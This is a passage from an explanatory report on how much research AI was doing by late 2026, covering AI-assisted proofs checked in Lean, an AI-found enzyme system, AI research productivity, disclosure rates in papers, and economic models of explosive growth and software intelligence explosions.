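They also have to make sure that the Lean version and the written paper contain the same argument. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but the argument in the paper is not the one the computer checked.

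### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It states that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude in about six weeks.

Alpöge chose the approach. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

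He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean because the machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical language was more than 250,000 pages long. The next day, the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that the central theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, according to checks documented by Andrew Sutherland of MIT.

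Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. He also confirmed a 76,000-line version, which was posted five days after the original and is more than 200 times shorter.

It is hard to say how much of this proof is the AI's work. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* describes it as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines find what neither could have found alone. An earlier attempt gives that view some support. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had been unable to resolve the hypothesis when asked to, though it produced a new result about the zeta function's zeros as a by-product. The November attempt may have succeeded because of Alpöge's direction, but the models may also have improved since August.

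### The results of October 2026

AI worked with less human direction on some of the other problems. As recently as August, its greatest mathematical successes were answers to questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The most important came in May, when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. By October, AI was settling questions that whole fields had built on.

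On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns long lists of rules, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that, if the variables can take enough different values, finding an assignment that obeys just 1% of the rules is NP-hard, even when some assignment obeys 99%. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. It follows that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard.

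People posed the conjecture and spent two decades working on its consequences before the AI proved it. OpenAI published the proof with a Lean version. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Her assessment is evidence that AI can do more than recombine methods it has read about.

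Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any combination of values for n yes-or-no variables meets a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. Better algorithms reduce this to 2^(cn) for some c below 1, and the hypothesis was that c can't go below a certain positive minimum. The AI found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so on large enough problems it beats 2^(cn) for every positive c. The algorithm has little practical use so far because it needs enormous hardware, but more than 800 published papers had relied on the hypothesis, according to an Anthropic estimate reported in GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

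OpenAI's model found the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, and a Lean check followed the next day, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. People contributed mainly after the discovery. Three scientists spent ten days making the proof readable, and two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organize an outside review. Anthropic announced a nearly identical refutation within hours of OpenAI and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm, also on 16 October, with no human input.

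OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture two days after that. Christopher Sogge posed the conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, in 1991. Mathematicians knew that a proof would settle two other central conjectures in analysis, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. They had settled Kakeya in three dimensions only in 2025, but the AI proof covers every dimension. OpenAI had a Lean version by 19 October and published it with the paper a week later.

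In late November, within hours of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI published Lean-verified proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the question, open since 1979, as a simpler relative of P versus NP. Two companies reaching the same results so close together is good evidence that these weren't lucky accidents. Because the companies' results overlap, adding up their announcements would count some discoveries twice.

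OpenAI has announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. That result is harder to count because a committee of five physicists is keeping the 1,147-page argument private until they are convinced it is correct.

### Is a proof enough?

Nobody yet understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out when the checks came in. In September, winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had published an open letter about this kind of result, which 28 medallists have signed. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding (quoted in Marshall, 2026, *Vitesse contre rigueur, comment l'IA change la recherche scientifique*). One of the medallists, Terence Tao, compared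 the AI companies to people who dump raw carcasses on a village's common table and announce that they have solved its food problem.

Mathematicians disagree about how serious this is. Revue21's *Maths et IA* (2026) reports that the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin said after OpenAI's release of 6 October that the company had annihilated his field of research. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, considers such fears exaggerated. He argues in a guest post, described in news.at's *Mathematik und KI*, that solving a field's central problem marks the edge of what is known, and that believing it finishes the field is as naive as believing the periodic table finished chemistry. He expects choosing worthwhile problems to become more important than producing proofs.

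Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the Exponential Time Hypothesis, worries that people could end up mainly verifying what AI discovers, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. The case of his own hypothesis is fairly encouraging, because researchers posted simpler refutations within days. The Riemann proof will probably take much longer to understand.

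If mathematical research is meant to produce understanding as well as theorems, AI has done a smaller share of it than the list of theorems suggests. But mathematicians wouldn't keep the rest of the work for long if AI also became good at explaining its proofs.

### An enzyme system nobody has explained

Biology has no equivalent of Lean's check of mathematical proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. If every agent worked throughout, the search took about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours a full-time worker puts in over ten years.

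Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), he didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them.

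If Mestre is right about the guidance, AI did the searching but people supplied much of the idea, which would make this a weaker example of automated discovery than the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. More computing alone probably won't answer that, because someone has to make the enzymes and test them in a laboratory. The system may turn out to be useless for editing genes.

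This is also why AI discoveries are much harder to list in biology than in mathematics. A database search can produce thousands of candidates overnight, but if laboratories can test only a few dozen a month, the number of candidates is a poor measure of how much biology AI has done.

### AI research on AI

AI research doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments, and many researchers think research taste is the main thing people still contribute to it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models' research taste on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, but the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison.

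Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, meaning it needed about 43% as much compute to make the same progress. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, they overtook the experts only about three and a half months before Opus 5.5.

This is a strong result, because the comparison uses the best human attempt, not the average one. But somebody had already chosen the eight problems. A company also has to decide which problems to use its chips on, and whether a technique that works in a small experiment will still work in a large model.

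Google DeepMind's experience suggests that such abilities don't automatically make a company faster. In October 2026, the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. The recent Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

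In an interview published on 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October report deserves more weight because it includes measurements, but a steady index doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing. If improvements are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI.

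METR's estimate for Anthropic is much higher, with AI alone having raised the company's pace to roughly 1.7 times its old level. The two companies may differ, or the two estimates may measure different things. Stewart also points to signs of AI uplift in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, though more code does not necessarily mean faster research.

### How many papers use AI?

AI's presence in papers is the easiest share to measure, but the answer depends on what researchers look for.

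| Papers | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics preprints, April 2026 | Authors acknowledge using AI | 4% |
| Mathematics preprints, August 2026 | Authors acknowledge using AI | 25% |
| Preprints in two areas of mathematics, mid-September 2026 | Authors report using AI for the mathematics | 35% |
| New mathematics papers, late November 2026 | Authors disclose AI contributions | About half |
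| Biomedical papers published in December 2025 | The text shows signs of AI help | 90% |
| 75,000 papers published since 2023 | Authors disclose AI writing tools | 0.1% |

The first two rows come from Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (2026), and the late November figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, disclosure rose about twelvefold in seven months. Some of that rise must reflect a change in disclosure habits, since authors who used AI in April may have seen no reason to mention it.

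For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked all 152 new preprints in classical analysis and representation theory from one week in September. Fifty-three reported using AI for the mathematics, 8 reported using it only for things like language and figures, 6 reported not using it, and 85 had no statement about AI. The share that used AI for the mathematics was therefore between 35% and 91%, depending on how many of those 85 used it this way. De Bie, who wrote to the authors to ask for a statement, thinks 35% is probably too low. The publisher Springer plans to make such statements compulsory by the end of the year, which will raise the disclosed share even if use stays the same.

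Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) gives a figure far above earlier estimates, but few papers disclose that help. Researchers at Peking University found that only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed using AI writing tools, as did only one in 40 of the papers they suspected of using them, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). The Scientist reports that most articles with suspected AI use didn't disclose it, whether or not the journal had a policy.

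The 90% is the share of papers with AI-assisted writing, not the share of biology research done by AI. A researcher who spends two years on an experiment and has a chatbot tidy the abstract counts the same as one who has agents do the whole analysis.

### Results, hours and pace

Abrishami's count comes closer to measuring who found the results. In August, 6% of mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution, about a quarter of those that mentioned AI. That was before OpenAI released 721 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, nearly as many papers as De Bie's two areas receive in five weeks. Lean had checked about 42% of the main results. OpenAI accepted that the rest might contain errors, and withdrew three papers the next day. By number of papers, AI's share of new mathematical results is probably still well below half, though AI accounts for nearly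 all of the famous problems solved in the autumn of 2026.

Nobody has measured how many hours of research AI replaces. If half of all mathematics papers use AI and it saves a fifth of the work on each, it replaces a tenth of the hours, but the fifth is a made-up figure. DeepMind's 88% doesn't measure the time saved either, because a person may have spent five minutes or five days on each code change.

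This measure hardly fits the famous proofs, since mathematicians had failed for 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Using AI in place of people can also be expensive. OpenAI reportedly spent $15 million on its Navier–Stokes result and ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel. If a mathematician costs $150,000 a year, that money would pay for 100 years of human work, which might still not have produced a solution.

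Better data on hours would have to come from research organizations themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, as well as the share of research budgets spent on computing. A company could learn more by choosing at random which projects may use agents and then comparing how many hours the projects take. Few companies would want to withhold their best tools from half their projects, but some might accept a trial of a few weeks.

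The change in the pace of research matters most for the research claim, but estimates exist only for AI companies, and they range from no significant speed-up to about 1.7 times. Mathematics has moved faster than people expected. Some forecasters had predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would remain unsolved until 2035, and in October Tao suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050. But AI companies choose famous problems as targets, so progress on those is weak evidence of the pace on the thousands of questions that ordinary papers answer. A fairer test would fix a broad list of open problems in advance and record how many are solved each year. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved research problems expanded in July 2026, is a start, but it has no matching record of how quickly mathematicians solved such problems before AI.

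## Could an AI workforce make the economy grow ten times faster?

World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. Some researchers think AI able to do almost all human work could make growth ten times as fast. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. At that rate the economy would double every 2.6 years and be almost 14 times as large after ten. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) requires output to be at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes a quick recovery from a disaster. Even China never sustained growth of more than about 10% a year while it was catching up with richer countries.

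The argument for explosive growth rests mainly on the claim that labour is the one major input an economy can't increase by investing, and that AI would remove this limit. It doesn't require AI to be cleverer than people.

### Why more machines aren't enough

A common production function for a whole economy is

Y = A·K^0.4·L^0.6

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. If capital doubles and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or 1.32. The extra machines add less than the first ones did because there are no extra people to operate them. Davidson gives the example of laptops, which make people more productive until everyone who could use one has one.

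This limits how far an economy can grow by saving. Suppose capital is worth three years of output, the economy invests 25% of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by 3.3% a year (25% ÷ 3, minus 5%). Once capital has doubled, output is only 1.32 times as large, so capital is worth about 4.5 years of output. Investing the same 25% now makes capital grow by just 0.5% a year. Only more workers or better technology can speed growth up again.

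Economists call an input accumulable if an economy can get more of it by investing output. Machines are accumulable. Labour hasn't been accumulable in rich countries since about 1880, because families have had fewer children as they have grown richer. Davidson argues that before then, more output led to more people, more people had more ideas, and growth gradually accelerated. AI that could do everything workers do would make labour accumulable again, since a firm could get more of it by buying chips and robots.

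If capital and labour both double, output doubles too (2^0.4 × 2^0.6 = 2), because an economy could build a copy of every factory from the same design and staff it with a copy of every worker. After the doubling, capital is still worth three years of output, so the next round of investment brings as large a percentage gain as the last. The economy can keep growing at the same rate for as long as it can build more machines and AI workers, even if nobody invents anything.

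That rate depends on how much of its output the economy invests and how much the machines and AI workers cost. Suppose the machines and AI workers last a long time, and it takes $1 of them to produce $1 of output a year. An economy that invests 30% of its output then grows by 30% a year. If it takes $3 of them, the economy grows by 10% a year.

### Why growth could accelerate

So far technology has stayed fixed, but AI workers would presumably do research too. If each doubling of capital and labour also led to enough research to raise A by 10%, output would grow to 2.2 times its previous level while the inputs doubled. The economy would then have 10% more to invest per machine and worker. Ignoring wear and tear, inputs that were growing by 10% a year would now grow by 11%, and by 12.1% after the next doubling.

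Ten per cent is a round number, and the true figure depends on how quickly researchers use up the easier ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that a 1% increase in research effort eventually improves technology by about 0.32%. Doubling research effort would therefore raise A by about 25% (2^0.32 ≈ 1.25).

With that estimate, growth can accelerate even if copying every machine and worker doesn't quite double output, perhaps because land or energy is scarce. The threshold is a rise of 60%, since

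1.60 × 1.25 = 2.

Growth accelerates if doubling the physical inputs raises output by more than 60%, because better technology then more than makes up the shortfall from a full doubling. Erdil and Besiroglu express this threshold as an exponent of 0.68 (2^0.68 ≈ 1.60) and think the real exponent is well above it.

Growth needn't accelerate quickly. If doubling the inputs doubles output, each doubling raises the growth rate by a quarter, so tripling the growth rate takes five doublings (1.25^5 ≈ 3). If inputs grew 10% a year at first, their growth rate would reach 30% after roughly 20 years, assuming technology kept pace. Davidson also found models in which growth takes a few decades to reach 30% after AI can replace workers, though he expects the real change to take years.

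Taken literally, some of these equations imply that output becomes infinite on a particular date. Davidson replies that every growth model applies only within a limited range, and that an economy would run into physical limits long before that date. That is a good defence of using the models, but it doesn't establish how long the acceleration would last.

### Growth without better technology

Erdil and Besiroglu's review describes three possible drivers of explosive growth. One is increasing returns, in which output grows by more than the inputs do. The other two could work even if AI never made a discovery.

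One is the speed at which an economy could add AI workers. In a model with no technological progress, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of the computing needed to do one person's work, including electricity, and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate c at $15,000 by assuming that such an AI needs as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second, and pricing that computation on NVIDIA's H100 chip. The table shows how much the answer depends on this cost.

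| Cost per AI worker | Share of output the economy must save |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 100% |
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $1,500 | 4% |

Western countries have often saved 20% of their output. But if a brain does 10^16 operations a second, also a plausible estimate, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and explosive growth is impossible at that price. However, if chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, an AI worker that cost $15,000 then now costs about $4,500, and the savings rate required for explosive growth falls to about 9%.

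These figures exclude robot bodies and the rise in chip prices that such a boom would cause. They also assume that equipment hardly wears out. If it lost 30% of its value each year, the 20% in the middle row would become 40%. That rate is high, but some countries, including several in East Asia, have reached it.

A subtler problem is that people may not want to consume all this output. A larger population can buy more of the same goods, but if only the number of AIs doubles, each person has to consume twice as much. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder without new products. They answer that raising everyone in a typical country to the living standards of its richest residents would multiply output many times over with no new technology.

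The remaining driver is a one-off jump in output from rapid automation. This could be very large even if people still had to do some of the work. Imagine that AI makes 90% of tasks so cheap that they no longer limit output, and everyone moves to the other 10%, so that each of those tasks has ten times as many workers as before. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the work that goes into each task. If output starts at 1, automation changes it to

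1/Y = (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 1/10) = 0.01

so output rises a hundredfold. If the displaced workers stayed at home instead, it would rise only tenfold.

If output rises a hundredfold, growth averages more than 30% a year if the rise takes less than about 17 years, but only 12% if it takes 40. Most of the growth comes near the end, because the last few tasks hold back all the others until AI can do them too. Under less favourable assumptions, such as people keeping a quarter of all tasks and an elasticity of one-third, output rises eightfold, which would have to happen within eight years to count as explosive.

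The least realistic assumption in this calculation is that AI work costs nothing, since AI workers need chips. If AI added only nine times as much work as people had been putting into each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

### How likely is explosive growth?

Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10% in his main text, and gives a best guess of about 30% in an appendix. He sees a 45% chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do any job a person can do remotely, which he thinks would soon lead to capable robots. If such AI arrives, he sees an 80% chance that it would tend to produce explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it, which together give 60%. Multiplying that by 45% gives 27%, and he adds a little for explosive growth from other causes. He says these numbers are not at all robust,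 and that on another day his overall estimate might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all economic tasks, and they call estimates below 20% unreasonably low. Epoch AI's summary of their review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, describes the odds as perhaps slightly better than even. Davidson's estimate on the same assumption is 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu instead cite his 30% figure, which is his overall estimate and does not assume that advanced AI arrives.

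Many growth models predict explosive growth once AI can replace workers, which is stronger evidence than a single model would be. But they all describe an economy that nobody has observed, and most reach the result in the same way, by assuming that labour can be accumulated as capital can. If regulation, scarce materials or tasks that only people can do limited growth, most of the models would be wrong at once. The estimates of 50% and 60% therefore depend mainly on judgements about obstacles that the basic equations leave out.

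### Simulating the transition

The calculations above mostly begin with AI that can already replace workers. *GATE* simulates how an economy might get there, using a loop with four steps:

1. The economy invests in chips and in research on hardware and software. Together these increase its effective compute, which is computing capacity adjusted for the efficiency of the software. Three times as many chips running algorithms that are twice as efficient give six times the effective compute.
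2. It divides this compute between training and inference. More training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, while more inference puts more digital workers on each automated task.
3. Automated work combines with human work and other capital to produce output.
4. The economy invests part of the extra output in more compute, and the loop begins again.

The loop slows down because chips and factories cost more if the economy tries to build them too quickly, research has diminishing returns, and tasks that AI can't yet do limit total output. Users can also add a fixed resource such as land, and can choose whether people who lose their work move to other tasks or leave the workforce for good.

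*GATE* projects growth for whatever settings a user chooses, so it has no single forecast. Its feedback loop can make growth accelerate, but how fast and how soon depends on inputs such as how much compute full automation would need, which nobody knows.

Its basic version is probably too optimistic about investment. It assumes a benevolent planner who foresees the returns to AI and invests to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Real investors are unsure whether AI will pay off, and they can't capture all the benefits of research that competitors copy, so they would probably spend less. The model has optional settings to account for the uncertainty and the copying. It also leaves out shortages of training data, which could slow AI down, and all technological progress outside AI, which would add to growth.

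### Agent World and Tool World

RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares Agent World, where AI can replace people completely, with Tool World, where it only assists them. Sytsma ran a growth model 1,000 times for 2025 to 2045, each time with different assumptions about AI. In the model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. Growth in Agent World is higher than in Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6.

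By 2045, the Agent World economy is 3.6 times as large as the Tool World one on average. The results table gives 3.55, which Sytsma rounds to "three times" in one place and "nearly four" in another. A few extreme simulations, in which Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger, pull this average up. The median growth rates are 4.6% and 2.0%, and 20 years of growth at those rates makes Agent World only about 1.7 times as large:

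(1.046 ÷ 1.020)^20 ≈ 1.65.

Growth of 4.6% would be remarkable for a rich country but far from explosive. In about 2% of the simulations, Tool World grows slightly faster, because agents are inefficient and there are few chips to run them on.

Explosive growth appears mainly where agents take over research. Agents add little to growth when they make up less than a quarter of the research workforce. When they make up at least 90%, the growth rate by 2045 is at least 25 percentage points higher than in Tool World, according to the summary, though other passages put the difference at 15 or 30 points. Tool World grows at about 2%, so a 25-point difference would bring growth to about 27%, close to the 30% threshold.

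Sytsma interprets this as a threshold effect, in which partial use of agents captures only a fraction of the benefit. Part of the effect comes from how percentages work. A 50% share means one agent for each human researcher, a 90% share means nine, and a 99.9% share means 999. If the number of humans stays the same, going from 50% to 90% therefore adds far more researchers than going from 10% to 50%, and the top group includes simulations with enormous numbers of agents. A laboratory could also reach 90% by replacing nine of its ten researchers with nine agents, but it would have no more researchers than before.

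These results depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. The table gives the main ones for Agent World.

| Assumption | Range | Evidence, as Sytsma rates it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the price of computing | 15% | Some |
| Share of output invested in computing hardware | 0.3–10% | Limited |
| Full-time AI workers per unit of computing | 0.00001–0.01 | No direct evidence |
| Human workers that one agent equals in production | 1–10 | No direct evidence |
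| Human researchers that one agent equals | 1–20 | No direct evidence |
| Year when agents can begin to multiply themselves | 2026–2030 | Pure speculation |

The results depend most on the number of AI workers per unit of computing, and the highest value assumed for this number is a thousand times the lowest. The average of 1,000 simulations mostly reflects where the author set such limits, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. Some assumptions favour Agent World, namely that agents are never less productive than people, can replace them in every kind of work, and are safe, and that the economy adopts them without disruption or political resistance. The assumed fall in the price of computing looks too slow, which works against Agent World. A 49% annual gain in performance per dollar cuts the price of a given amount of computing by about a third each year.

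### How fast could robots and factories multiply?

Sustained explosive growth would almost certainly need robots, because an AI workforce made up only of software would leave the physical work to people. If physical tasks were a third of all tasks, the one-off jump calculated earlier would be ninefold instead of a hundredfold, and even that would require office workers to move into jobs such as construction and nursing.

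Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, which suggests that the hardware can do skilled work if something intelligent controls it. The robots might also be cheap. A $30,000 machine that replaces a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks if it runs around the clock.

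Binder, a researcher at Open Philanthropy's successor Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He starts with US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and replaces the human workers with robots and chips. He then applies John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand by reinvesting its own products. If a set of industries can produce everything needed for a copy of itself in one year, including the robots, the economy doubles in a year.

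| Version of the automated economy | Time to double physical output |
|---|---|
| 2017 American production methods, everything reinvested | About a year |
| The same, with delays for construction | Well under two years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | Closer to two years than one |

Even an economy that doubled every two years would grow 41% a year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. There is little reason to build many more factories because there would be nobody to work in them. Robots and chips are such a small part of total output that making them ten times as expensive hardly changes the result.

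But Binder measures physical output, such as steel, machines and electricity, while explosive growth is defined by GDP. If goods became extremely cheap and people spent most of their money on services they wanted other people to provide, GDP could grow far more slowly than the number of factories. His estimate also describes an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's economy, he expects overall production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four years.

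Robot production starts from a low base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast that number has been growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
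| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The six-month figure for humanoids is a poor guide to the future, because their numbers are tiny and most buyers want them for research or marketing. The number of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, has grown the slowest.

Demand for robots would change completely if they could do most manual jobs. To see how industry might respond, Denain and Rivière looked at past emergencies. US production of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, such shocks made the yearly growth multiplier 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. The same increase for robots would give doubling times of 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

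Building new factories would cause the first delay. A fast project takes six to nine months in China and usually more than two years in the West, though Western firms could convert a car plant in six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the current world supply of some types is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

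Denain and Rivière think that if demand took off at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million robots working around the clock would supply as many hours as 42 million full-time employees, a little over 1% of the world's workforce. If production then doubled every year, as Binder's figures suggest it could in an automated economy, robots would match the hours of today's entire workforce in about 2036. Denain and Rivière assume people run the factories throughout. Robots that helped build more robots could shorten these times, but only after the first few waves had been built.

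## If AI agents did the research, how fast would discovery go?

AI that could do all the work of researchers would speed up discovery, but the acceleration might not last. Researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so maintaining the same pace takes more and more effort. Progress keeps accelerating only if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. In research on AI software, most estimates put these two growth rates close together. Much other science also has to wait for laboratory experiments and clinical trials.

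### How research effort becomes progress

Economists describe the race between effort and difficulty with an idea production function, an equation linking the rate of technological progress to research effort and to the progress already made. A common version is

growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

where S is the level of technology, R is research effort and c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.75, a common assumption, 100 times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast (100^0.75). AI researchers might lose less speed than this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites evidence that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers comes from a decline in average ability as the profession grows, which copying an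 AI would avoid because each copy is as able as the original.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results in many industries, products and firms, and found that effort was rising while each researcher achieved less. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of computer chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the economy as a whole, they estimate β is 3.1 if λ is 1. At that value, once technology has doubled, each further 1% improvement takes about 8.6 times (2^3.1) as much research effort as it did before the doubling.

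### The feedback loop in AI research

AI research differs from most other research because its product could also do the research. If better software lets each AI researcher run on half as many chips, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. R is then proportional to S, and

growth rate of S ∝ S^λ · S^(−β) = S^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, each software improvement makes the next one come faster. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the same threshold. If progress accelerates in this way on a fixed stock of chips, it is called a software intelligence explosion. The equation assumes that AI does all of the research, but the speed-ups that companies report today still depend on people.

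If λ is 1 and r is 1.2, β is 0.83. When the software doubles in quality, there are twice as many researchers, but each further 1% improvement takes 1.78 times as much work (2^0.83). The next doubling takes 1.78 ÷ 2 = 0.89 times as long as the last, or about 11% less time. If r is 0.8, each further 1% improvement takes 2.38 times as much work, and each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last.

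The table shows how these small differences compound if the first doubling takes a month. That is at the fast end of a rough guess by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months at the time.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a 1,000-fold improvement | Time to a million-fold improvement |
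|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 months | 14 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | Under 3 months | Under 3 months |

Even if r is below 1, software could improve a lot in the first year. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r at 0.7, it would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think the best AI was already improving about this fast from all causes, including more chips, but the 30-fold improvement would come when AI could already do everything its developers do.

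With r at 1.2, the equation implies infinitely good software after about nine months. Physical limits would prevent that, as they would in the growth models that predict infinite output, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does, which suggests a lot of room for improvement.

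### Is r above 1?

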